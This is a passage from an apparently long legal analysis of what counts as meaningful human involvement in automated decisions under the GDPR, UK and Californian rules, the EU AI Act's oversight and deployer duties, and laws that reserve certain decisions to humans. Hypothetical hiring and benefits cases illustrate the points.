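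CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart imposed a much larger fine on Uber in August 2026, €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

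Uber told Reuters that it would appeal (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the authority is right that nobody was involved, the case does not help settle how much human involvement would have been enough. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further than Article 22 and requires a person to make decisions of this kind.

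### How regulators test involvement

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put a first version of its criteria out for consultation in March 2025 (*Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). It drew on existing guidelines, research, a few court decisions and its staff's experience, and published the final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a four-part framework covering people, technology and its design, process, and governance. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out.

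In the benefits agency, the first part would mean asking whether the officer knows enough to disagree with the score. The second would mean looking at the officer's screen, which shows a half-page summary before the surgeon's letter. Process would cover the four hundred files a day, and governance would require someone to be responsible for noticing that nobody can read that many. A competent, conscientious officer could still fail this test because of how the agency has arranged the work.

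The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. It described many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems as too optimistic. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer therefore needs evidence that the review works, and experiments on human reviewers give it reason to be cautious.

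The most detailed criteria so far come from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
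- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement, so the clerk and the analyst in the benefit claim could not make up for an inattentive officer.

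The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee's repeated lateness. If an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful. This case is easy because the manager can understand everything the system did. A prediction based on hundreds of variables is harder to review, so the draft treats heavy reliance on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, as a reason to look more closely at what the human did.

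These criteria are not final. The ICO published the draft guidance on March 31, 2026 and closed its consultation on May 29. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO expected at the time to finish the guidance over the summer. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on September 30. In *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated November 13, 2026, the Commission still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

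Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those automating their recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Many employers claimed to have human review, but the regulator found that this review was often inconsistent or superficial, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Findings from 30 selected employers can't establish how common the problem is across the country, but they do show that organisations can lose track of whether a person or a system is making the decision, without intending to evade the law.

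### The UK permits what the EU prohibits

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, an organisation that provides safeguards may generally let a system make significant decisions alone. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

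The four safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted, so a British benefits agency could not automatically refuse the warehouse worker based on her medical reports unless it met one of the Act's narrower conditions. An organisation also cannot automate a significant decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which it does not have to weigh the effects on the individual.

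The Act itself defines a decision as solely automated where there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The definition does not mention the authority, information or time available to the person involved, which is why the regulator's guidance is important. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

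The same Act gives the intelligence services a much weaker test. For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence it. The officer who signs four hundred refusals a day without reading them has that opportunity, so the refusals would not be automated decisions under this test, though they very probably would be under the general one.

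The UK's approach reduces the incentive to hire a nominal reviewer. An employer who can lawfully automate a decision gains less by pretending that a person made it, and may prefer to fund a proper appeal instead. But people more often have to challenge a decision after it has taken effect, which is tolerable for a refused credit card but harder on someone who needs the money this month or doesn't expect an objection to succeed.

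### California asks what the reviewer did

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. According to Rijo, the duties apply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

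Under the Californian test, human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The test is close to the British draft but puts more emphasis on evidence from outside the system. A loan officer who carefully studied only the score could fail it if the applicant had also sent proof of a new job.

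An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. The regulator dropped this provision before adopting the rules. As a result, California and the EU can treat the same loan differently. If the officer meets all three conditions but follows the score in nearly every case, the Californian rules do not apply, while under SCHUFA the score may itself count as the decision.

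### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that has since delayed parts of the AI Act. The new Article 22 would have listed the cases in which organisations may automate a decision, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also have allowed organisations to rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

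The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, seem unwilling to restructure Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council compromise appeared to have removed the structural changes. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position as of summer 2026, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The existing article remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

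### Twenty candidates out of 500

An employer advertises a job and receives 500 applications. A model scores each applicant's likely performance, keeps the 20 with the highest scores and sends the others a rejection. A recruiter then carefully reads those 20 applications, interviews six people and hires one. The employer says a human makes every hiring decision.

Suppose that 40 of the applicants could do the job well, and that the model finds 15 of them.

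| | Applicants | Could do the job well | Could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the recruiter | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected by the system | 480 | 25 | 455 |

The recruiter can correct the five mistakes in the first row, but even a skilled and independent-minded recruiter cannot help the 25 people in the second.

The employer has made 500 decisions but described them as one. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations which misidentify the decision are more likely to be wrong about whether a person was involved in it. The recruiter was meaningfully involved in the decisions about the 20, by any of the tests, but had no involvement in those about the other 480. The preamble to the GDPR gives this kind of recruiting as an example of a significant automated decision, and the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls CV screening and ranking tools a textbook case.

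In the UK the employer may proceed if its system does not use sensitive data, but it must give all 480 the four safeguards. Its rejections must mention the software.

In the EU, solely automated screening of job applications also needs an exception under Article 22. Under the 2017 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist before it can enter into a contract with anyone. An employer with 500 has a weak case for needing it, because a recruiter spending three minutes on each application could read them all in 25 hours. Consent is a doubtful basis too, because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. Unless a national law authorises the screening, the employer with 500 applications is probably breaking Article 22.

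In California the 480 rejections would also lack human involvement, so from 2027 the employer would have to notify applicants and, if they asked, tell them how the system had assessed them. It might not have to let them opt out, because the rules make an exception for hiring tools that only assess someone's ability to do the job, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

The answer changes if the software only removes applicants who lack a nursing licence the job requires. Under the ICO draft, a system that applies a simple rule that a person set does not make its own decision.

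The answer is less clear if the software rejects nobody but ranks all 500 applicants, and the recruiter, who is free to open any file, stops after the first 20. The recruiter has authority over every application, but the British draft and the Californian rules both call for an actual review, and 480 people did not get one. SCHUFA also supports treating the decisions about them as solely automated if applicants ranked below 20th almost never get an interview. The employer could object that a recruiter with a pile of paper applications might also stop after 20. That would be unfair to the other 480, but their place in the pile would not depend on an automated judgment.

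Even sorting people into a slower queue may count as a solely automated decision. The Dutch state's lawyer advised on software that picks out applications for manual handling, according to a government paper in the records of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. The lawyer thought it likely that this selection could significantly affect people, but stressed that the courts had not settled the question. On that view, Canada's visa triage might fall under Article 22 if an EU country used it, even though an officer makes every refusal.

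The employer could have the recruiter read a random 50 of the 480 rejected applications. If 25 of the 480 were good candidates, the recruiter would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one and learning that the model was rejecting people it should have kept. The legal position of the other 430 would not change, because nobody had read their applications. To take all the rejections outside the rule, the recruiter would have to properly review every application before the letters went out. The employer bought the software to avoid this work, which would take about 24 hours.

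## Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, whether it decides alone or only advises an officer. Adding a person to the process does not remove this requirement, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if the organisation can show that a person was meaningfully involved in it. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision, although an EU job portal and a Brussels newspaper have told jobseekers that it does.

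### Which systems are high-risk

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this definition excludes some automated decision-making systems. Robodebt's averaging was a division that officials had fixed in advance, so the Act probably would not have covered it, though Canada's directive would have.

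The Act treats AI systems as high-risk in two cases. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, and the European Commission gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The annex also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the warehouse worker's agency would be using a high-risk system.

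The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, decides whether it is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. The classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives the system in its instructions, contracts and advertising. A company that advertises a general-purpose assistant with examples of recruiters ranking CVs can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding hiring in the small print. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can also become a provider. If the benefits agency set up an ordinary chatbot to assess disability claims, it would give the chatbot a high-risk purpose and would have to design the oversight itself.

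### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four situations in which this exemption is available. The system must be meant to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
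- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment "without proper human review";
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

Human review comes up only where software looks for patterns in past decisions. For example, a tool might compare last month's refusals with the agency's earlier practice and flag those that seem inconsistent with it. The agency can use the flags to choose which files to re-examine, as long as no result changes until somebody has properly reviewed the file.

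Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for. What people do can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot earn the exemption just by requiring a person to take part. The lender that paid someone to click "confirm" 10,000 times a month might have kept its decisions outside Article 22, but those clicks would not take its system out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

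Under the draft guidelines, tools that rank candidates or score their answers are high-risk regardless of who makes the appointment. This addresses a concern about AI in recruitment that a staff committee raised in a July 2026 letter published by Statewatch (2026). The committee wrote that a system which ranks candidates "may in reality be decisive" even when a person formally makes the decision.

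Small differences in what other hiring tools do can determine whether they qualify for the exemption. Data Protection Report gives the example of software that writes job descriptions. Turning a recruiter's list of tasks and necessary qualifications into text is a narrow procedural task. Software that works out the qualifications from a general description of the job does more than that, because those qualifications determine who can apply. Programs that extract information from CVs or schedule interviews can also qualify for the exemption.

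The exemption never applies to profiling. The warehouse worker's score of 78 is based on her health and work history, so it is profiling, and the system that produces it is high-risk.

The tool that gathered her records is a harder case. The Act's preamble gives linking data to other sources as an example of preparatory work. If the agency had bought its record-matching software as a separate product, the provider might have claimed the exemption, and the Act would then not have required anyone to design oversight into the stage where the error arose. The officer would still oversee the scoring system, but by then the namesake's job would appear to be the claimant's own.

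Providers who rely on the exemption must document their reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must enter.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight rule. Its opening paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This duty begins at the design stage, before anyone uses the system.

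Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a last safeguard, and a provider should not use it to make up for bad data. Of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a person in the loop, the corrective and resilience roles fit this aim best. The aim does not include hearing the claimant out or giving her reasons.

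The same paragraph extends the aim to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could matter a good deal in the benefits agency. The provider may have written in its instructions that officers should read every file, but it could hardly claim that busy officers skipping some was unforeseeable.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build a screen that shows the surgeon's letter next to the score, and could identify a second opinion on doubtful refusals as a measure for the agency to carry out.

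In both cases the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on the market. The provider knows the model best but may never have visited the agency, so it can recommend a second opinion without knowing that each officer already handles four hundred files a day.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

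1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system advises people who decide;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

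An officer who understood the system's limitations would know, for instance, that it sometimes confuses people who share a name. That would be a reason to compare the employment history with the medical file.

Interpreting the output correctly is a separate skill. An officer can easily mistake a score for a probability. If only 45% of claims that score 78 out of 100 fail the eligibility rules, an officer who reads the score as a 78% chance of failure will be far too confident in refusing the claim.

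The Act's clause on automation bias is weak. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and people can know about a bias and still have it. Similarly, people who have measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still see one as longer. Experiments can test whether warnings and training change what reviewers do.

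The power to override could have helped the warehouse worker most directly. A human in the loop can use it by declining to sign the refusal, and a human on the loop by reversing the refusal.

The stop button seems to come from machinery, where a halt is usually safe. Stopping a benefits system may leave people without money, so in a safe state existing payments would presumably continue and officers would process new claims by hand. The agency would need enough officers who still know how to do that work.

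All five are abilities, and an officer can have them without using them. On a literal reading, a provider could comply with paragraph 4 even if the officer who uses its system signs four hundred refusals a day without reading them. The provider could best answer a complaint by saying that it had made careful review possible.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

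The protection depends on the word "separately". If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1%. But the software picks out these faces because they resemble the person on the list, so a false match that fools one checker is more likely to fool the other. If the second checker wrongly confirms half of the false matches that got past the first, 5% get through. A second checker who can see that the first has already confirmed the match might stop even fewer.

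The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force might therefore not need two people to confirm a match, whereas a stadium turning away banned fans would. The exception is understandable when the police must act quickly, such as when a suspect is about to board a train, but it covers the authorities that can detain or deport someone the software has misidentified.

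### What the deployer has to do

Whether anyone uses the five abilities depends mostly on the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

The article does not mention time or set a maximum caseload. An officer who handles four hundred files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over a minute for each. The word "support" provides the most natural basis for objecting to this workload, but the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

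Some of the deployer's other duties strengthen oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Suspension can prevent further wrongful refusals, whereas an override corrects only one. If officers found three claimants with someone else's work record in a week, the agency might have to stop using the software altogether.

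Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If the provider designed the logs to record it, they could show how long an officer had a file open before refusing it. Six months may be too short for someone whose appeal takes a year. Deployers must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or assists a decision about them.

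Some organisations have extra duties before they first use such a system: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, plan what to do if harm occurs, and send the result to the supervisory authority. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment produces no score, so a difference of a few points cannot decide whether a person is involved.

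The warehouse worker could make more direct use of Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It therefore applies whether or not an officer was involved. The GDPR guarantees comparable information only for automated decisions, so a company with a plausible reviewer can argue that it owes no explanation under the GDPR, but it cannot use that argument against a request under Article 86.

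Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. The same maximum applies to providers who breach Article 14. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council extended this relief to somewhat larger firms. Each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so the benefits agency might not face fines.

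### "A qualified human in the loop"

EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article on the EU's job-search portal, says that under the AI Act no AI tool can make final hiring decisions "without a qualified ...". The next day, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) repeated the claim and attributed it to a European Commission statement. The EURES article lists the Commission's employment department among its authors, but carries a disclaimer that such articles do not necessarily reflect the Commission's view. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* gives recruitment agencies similar advice, but says only that no tool "should" decide alone.

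Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, Article 26 requires competent people to oversee it, and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. None of them requires a person to approve a hiring decision before it takes effect. An employer could satisfy all three while software sent out rejections, provided that a trained recruiter monitored the system and could reverse its decisions or stop it.

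The Act's exceptions also suggest that it does not generally require a person to take part in each high-risk decision. If it did, lawmakers would have had no reason to specify that two people must confirm a biometric match, or to forbid police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, as Article 26 does.

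A better argument for the EURES reading is that oversight has to be commensurate with the risk, so a regulator might conclude that only individual review is enough for some systems, such as those that automatically refuse disability benefits. But the authority would have to defend that conclusion for the particular system and its use, and it would not mean that Article 14 requires individual review in all hiring.

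Jobseekers often have the protection that EURES describes, but mainly because of the GDPR. The employer who let software reject 480 of 500 applicants was probably breaking Article 22, whatever oversight it had. The GDPR also gives people whose applications an organisation is allowed to decide automatically the right to ask for human review, which the EURES article lists too.

The mistake matters where an exception to Article 22 applies, as it may for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. An applicant who had read the EURES article would think the employer was acting illegally, and might complain about the wrong thing instead of asking for the review they are entitled to.

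### Article 14 or Article 22?

The two rules approach human control from different ends.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | High-risk AI systems, whoever decides |
| Who has the main duty | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider that designs the system |
| What a nominal reviewer changes | May make the decision look exempt | Nothing about the system's classification |
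| What an individual can demand | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where automation is allowed | Nothing under Article 14; an explanation under Article 86 |
| When it applies | Since 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 14 may protect people better because having a person in the process is not enough to satisfy it. The provider must still make the system understandable and give overseers the power to stop it. The article also allows oversight by someone who reviews many cases together, as Baum and Laux suggest.

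Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year on the software's recommendation, and 300 of those refusals are wrong because of a faulty rule. In one arrangement, hurried officers must sign off on every refusal and catch 2% of the errors, which saves six claimants. Because the six cases are spread over several officers, each officer may attribute the errors they see to bad luck.

In the other arrangement, the refusals go out automatically and a supervisor carefully reads a random 200 of them. On average, six of those will be wrong, and the chance of finding at least one error is more than 99%. Both arrangements find about the same number of errors, but only this one leads to the faulty rule, because the supervisor sees all six errors together and can recognise their common cause. The supervisor also has the authority to stop the system and reopen all 300 cases.

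The supervisor does better in this comparison because the errors share a cause. The warehouse worker's problem, however, is a mix-up that may have affected only her. The supervisor has a 2% chance of reading her file, so her error is no more likely to be caught than it would be by the hurried officers. An officer with enough time to compare the score with her medical file would be much more likely to catch it. The case for Article 14 is therefore strong when the alternative is token review, but weaker when the alternative is the meaningful involvement that Article 22 is supposed to require.

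Critics can also reply that "effective" has no agreed meaning. Suppose a provider tests its system by planting 100 errors in a set of claims, and trained officers find 40. The provider can report that oversight removes 40% of the errors, while a claimants' group can report that officers miss most of them. Article 14 contains no figure that would settle the dispute, and qualifications such as "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate" are also open to interpretation.

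Data protection law doesn't define "meaningful" with a number either, but courts have had years to apply Article 22 in cases involving lenders and drivers, and individuals can bring such cases themselves. Article 14 is closer to product safety law. A claimant can complain to the supervisory authority, but the article gives her no right to have anyone review her refusal. If the authority doesn't pursue her complaint because it has other priorities, she may never find out whether the oversight was effective.

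The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place, so a claimant can rely on both laws. An agency that refuses claims automatically needs a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR and, once the AI Act's duties apply, effective oversight under Article 14 of that Act. Many agencies that satisfy one requirement will not have satisfied the other. A law could authorise automatic refusals by a system that is impossible to understand, and a well-supervised system could still refuse people who were entitled to a human decision.

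### The postponement

None of the oversight duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cooley, 2026), less than a week before the duties for Annex III uses were due to start. A month later, the EURES article still gave the old start date.

Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 will now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The postponement does not cover the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on classification.

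The amendment does not mention Article 86, so formally the right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. A company could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027, and a claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk systems. Until a court decides, a claimant would be safer relying on the GDPR where it gives her the same information.

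Many systems will have longer to comply, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has put a single unit on the market by then can keep selling the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers organisations that use the tool, so they would not have to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, at the latest. That deadline would apply to the warehouse worker's agency if it already had its software when the duties began.

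The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour of the amendment, with 174 abstentions. The official reason for the amendment was that late standards and unready national authorities had made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay helped to speed the amendment through, and that more than 110 businesses in the EU had been among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

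Digital rights groups opposed the wider package that included the amendment, calling it a retreat from existing protections. An obvious complaint is that employers and agencies got extra time and could keep using their systems while the standards were late, yet the people whose applications they processed got no substitute for the oversight they had been promised.

The official reason for the delay is fairly convincing for providers, because redesigning a product is expensive and a provider that misjudged what "effective" requires might have to do it twice. It is much less convincing for deployers. An agency does not need a technical standard to train its officers or allow them to disagree with a score, yet the amendment also postponed Article 26.

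### Who will define "effective"

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on May 19, 2026, in three parts covering general principles, regulated products and the Annex III uses. The consultation period runs to July 23, a month longer than first planned (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

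They also deal only with whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 are meant to cover what its overseers must be able to do, which falls under Article 14. The amendment added Article 26 to the subjects the Commission has to cover, so deployers should eventually learn more about what "necessary support" means. It set no date for this guidance, although its preamble calls for such help to be in place "in due time".

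The most detailed guidance on effective oversight may come from a technical standard. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on August 7, 2026 and was open for public comment until October 7, according to the German standards body's listing (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft has no legal effect. If the final version appears in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities will have to presume that a provider who follows it has met the requirements it covers. Providers can still choose another method, but they would then have to show that it works.

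According to DIN, the document contains terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It is therefore more likely to specify what an override function should look like than how many refusals a benefits officer can properly review in a day.

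## Decisions that only a human may take

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, software may refuse people by itself as long as a competent person can step in. A few rules go further and bar software from making a particular decision, however accurate it is, so nobody needs to measure its error rate to apply them. Canada's directive does this at its upper two impact levels. Other rules cover a driver's account, an insurer's refusal of treatment, a court judgment and the launch of a nuclear weapon. But most of these rules define who must decide much more precisely than what deciding involves.

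### Work: closing an account

Under Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate the contractual relationship or the account" of someone who works through a platform "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which Uber's drivers relied on in court in Amsterdam.

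The rule applies to platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work in the EU, wherever the company is based. It protects self-employed people as well as employees. It does not cover services that mainly let people share assets, so a site for letting flats probably falls outside it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as under the GDPR.

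The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision. Article 10 requires platforms to employ people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. But these people oversee the system and evaluate its effects, and someone else may make the decision to close an account. Article 11 probably helps a driver more, because it requires the platform to give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect and to answer a request for review within two weeks. As in the Canadian visa cases, those reasons may become the main evidence that a person took the decision. Self-employed people who count as "business users" under another EU law do not get these rights under Article 11, although a human must still take any decision to close their accounts.

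"Equivalent detriment" is also open to argument. Suppose a courier who used to get 20 orders a day now gets one, because the software has lowered her priority. Her account is still open, but she has lost most of her income. A court could well find this equivalent to a suspension. If it did, platforms would need to know how far software can cut a courier's orders before a person has to make the decision.

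The rule also burdens platforms, which need someone on duty all night to make urgent suspensions. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver is drunk, software could suspend the account within a second, but the directive requires a person to do it. An exception allowing software to suspend an account for about an hour, until someone could review the case, would have done drivers little harm.

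The International Labour Organization's Convention 193, which its conference adopted in June 2026, takes the weaker approach of involving a person after the decision. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) explains that workers can request a review, with appropriate human involvement, if a platform suspends, deactivates or doesn't pay them. Software could therefore close an account before a person reviews the decision. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

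EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so in time, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute who finds the delay neither surprising nor dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or coming elections.

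An EU directive generally imposes no duties on private companies until national law implements it, so a driver in Berlin whose account Uber deactivates cannot sue under Article 10(5). The driver has to rely on Article 22 instead and argue about whether any human involvement in the decision was meaningful.

### Medicine: refusing treatment

California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. It governs how health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may determine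 medical necessity. They must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

This rule has the most useful wording in the group because it specifies what the person must look at as well as who the person must be. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft shows that the law already left these decisions to licensed professionals, but that does not guarantee that they read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although doctors made these decisions, nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care.

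The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. The doctor can then ring that person and ask what they read before refusing.

The ban does not mention approvals, and another subdivision restricts only who may "deny or modify" a request. The natural reading is that software may approve treatment by itself, as with Canada's visa tool. This reading makes more sense than a stricter one, since a quick approval rarely harms the patient. A stricter reading could still forbid automatic approvals, because approving a treatment also determines that it is necessary, which only a professional may do.

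"Delay" is harder to interpret. Suppose software sends doubtful requests to a physician with a four-day backlog and approves the rest at once. The software determines which patients wait, though the insurer could blame the wait on a shortage of physicians and point out that the law allows five business days for an ordinary request.

The law covers medical groups that carry out reviews for insurers. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the law does not define "other software tool". A spreadsheet might therefore count, which would avoid a dispute like Canada's over whether Chinook is AI. The rule applies to Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, only as far as federal approvals and funding allow. State insurance law largely does not apply to employers who pay their staff's medical bills directly instead of buying insurance.

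### Courts: judging law and evidence

Under Article 15 of Italy's general law on AI (Law 132 of 2025), when courts use AI, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing judgments or orders is "sempre riservata al magistrato", always reserved to the magistrate. The term "magistrato" includes public prosecutors as well as judges.

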